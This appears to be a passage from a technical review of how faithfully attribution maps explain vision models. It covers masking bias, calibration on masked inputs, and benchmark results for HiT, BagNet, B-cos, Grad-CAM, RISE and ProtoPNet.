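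Picard and colleagues prove that the problem exists even for linear models. Suppose a model computes 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the inputs are 1 and 4. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 4, so the second seems more important. But adding the same amount of noise to each input separately changes the output three times as much for the first, so the first seems more important. Testing with zeros therefore favours explanations that multiply each input by its weight, while testing with noise favours those that show only the weights.

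HiT's contributions resemble the first kind, which may be one reason their lead is larger with zeros than with blurring. HiT's maps still lead or tie with blurring, which is somewhat reassuring, though two kinds of filling are a small sample.

Vision transformers allow a better test because one can leave out a region's tokens instead of painting over the region. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this greatly reduces the bias, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends hiding tokens from attention for the same reason. HiT is well suited to this test, at least without pooling.

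Another solution is to train or calibrate the model on masked images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that such calibration makes LIME and SHAP explanations more accurate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of certain changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. The HiT paper describes no training with masked regions, so its insertion and deletion tests don't meet the training condition.

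### Benchmarks that include both kinds of explanation

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth address both the masking and calibration problems in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024). They divide each ImageNet image into 16 squares and fine-tune every model on a mixture of whole images and images with one blank square. They then blank out each square in turn, measure how much the logit drops, and compute the rank correlation between these drops and each square's importance according to the explanation. Doubling a model's logits, as in the earlier example, doesn't change the ranking of the drops.

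| Explanation | Network | Rank correlation | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 0.797 | 68.4 |
| Built in | B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 | 75.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, random starting image | ResNet-50 | 0.255 | 76.9 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.236 | 76.9 |
| RISE | ResNet-50 | 0.131 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning the models reversed the order of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.342 and 0.261 without it. After fine-tuning, the methods ranked almost the same whether the blank squares were filled with zeros, noise or a blurred image.

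The gap between BagNet and B-cos suggests that local evidence matters more than an exact sum. Both models have exact contributions, but only BagNet computes each one from a small window, so blanking out a square should lower the model's logit by roughly that square's contribution. IsoPartFormer should do well for the same reason, and its isolated parts predicted the effects of removal well in its designers' own test. HiT falls between BagNet and B-cos in how local its evidence is, but it is not known whether its score would also fall between theirs.

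Hesse and colleagues also found that post-hoc methods scored lower on a ViT-Base than on a ResNet-50, and that more accurate networks generally had less accurate explanations. Removing bias terms improved the scores of almost all methods, which supports the decision to leave biases out of B-cos networks. However, the benchmark can't test the fine detail in a map, because each square is 56 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. When the researchers used 64 smaller squares, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. The benchmark also removes only one square at a time, so it doesn't show how well an explanation accounts for combinations of squares.

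The results look different in *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), an earlier benchmark with 50 species of computer-generated birds. Each bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, and the researchers can remove any of these without leaving a blank patch. They trained the models on both complete birds and birds with missing parts. The overall score averages three measures: whether an explanation finds all the important parts, ranks them correctly, and distinguishes between classes. The last column gives the ranking score alone, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no correlation.

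| Explanation | Network | Overall score | Ranking of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | BagNet | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Relevance propagation (Chefer and colleagues) | ViT-Base | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Built in | B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| RISE | ViT-Base | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Rollout | ViT-Base | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Built in | ProtoPNet | 0.48 | 0.24 |

BagNet has the highest overall score, but RISE on a vision transformer ranks the parts slightly better. Rollout ranks them as well as BagNet does, and its overall score is low mainly because it gets zero for distinguishing between classes. ProtoPNet ranks the parts worse than chance. Hesse and colleagues urge caution when comparing different types of explanation, since there is more than one way to turn matching prototypes into a score for each part. But they also found that 26.3% of the image regions that ProtoPNet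 matched to prototypes didn't touch any part of the bird that could identify its species.

Recent benchmarks add little to this comparison. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) tested 13 methods on eight convolutional networks and transformers under the same conditions, but all 13 are post-hoc. A method's ranking on convolutional networks poorly predicted its ranking on transformers. Rollout and AttnLRP could explain only one of the seven transformers, because the others have no class token whose attention covers the whole image. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the FunnyBirds tests, but only with the benchmark's three ordinary networks.

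Other recent evidence comes from researchers testing their own models. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes transformers that produce an explanation in a single run. These explanations matched or beat KernelSHAP, which needed 500 runs, in 31 of 36 comparisons across nine datasets. This count excludes a tenth dataset, of satellite images. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) reports that a classifier's built-in masks had better insertion and deletion scores than occlusion, a post-hoc method that covers one region at a time. But occlusion found the most important pixels sooner, and the masks overtook it only after about 20% of the pixels had changed.

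### The location of evidence and its content

A faithful map shows where the evidence was but not which feature the model used there. If HiT mistakes an egret for a heron and its map highlights the neck, the cause could be the neck's shape, its colour or the texture of its feathers. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that many of HiT's errors come from features that similar classes share. Comparing the "heron" and "egret" maps would show which patches contributed more to the wrong answer, but finding out why requires a different test, such as changing the colour of the neck while keeping its shape.
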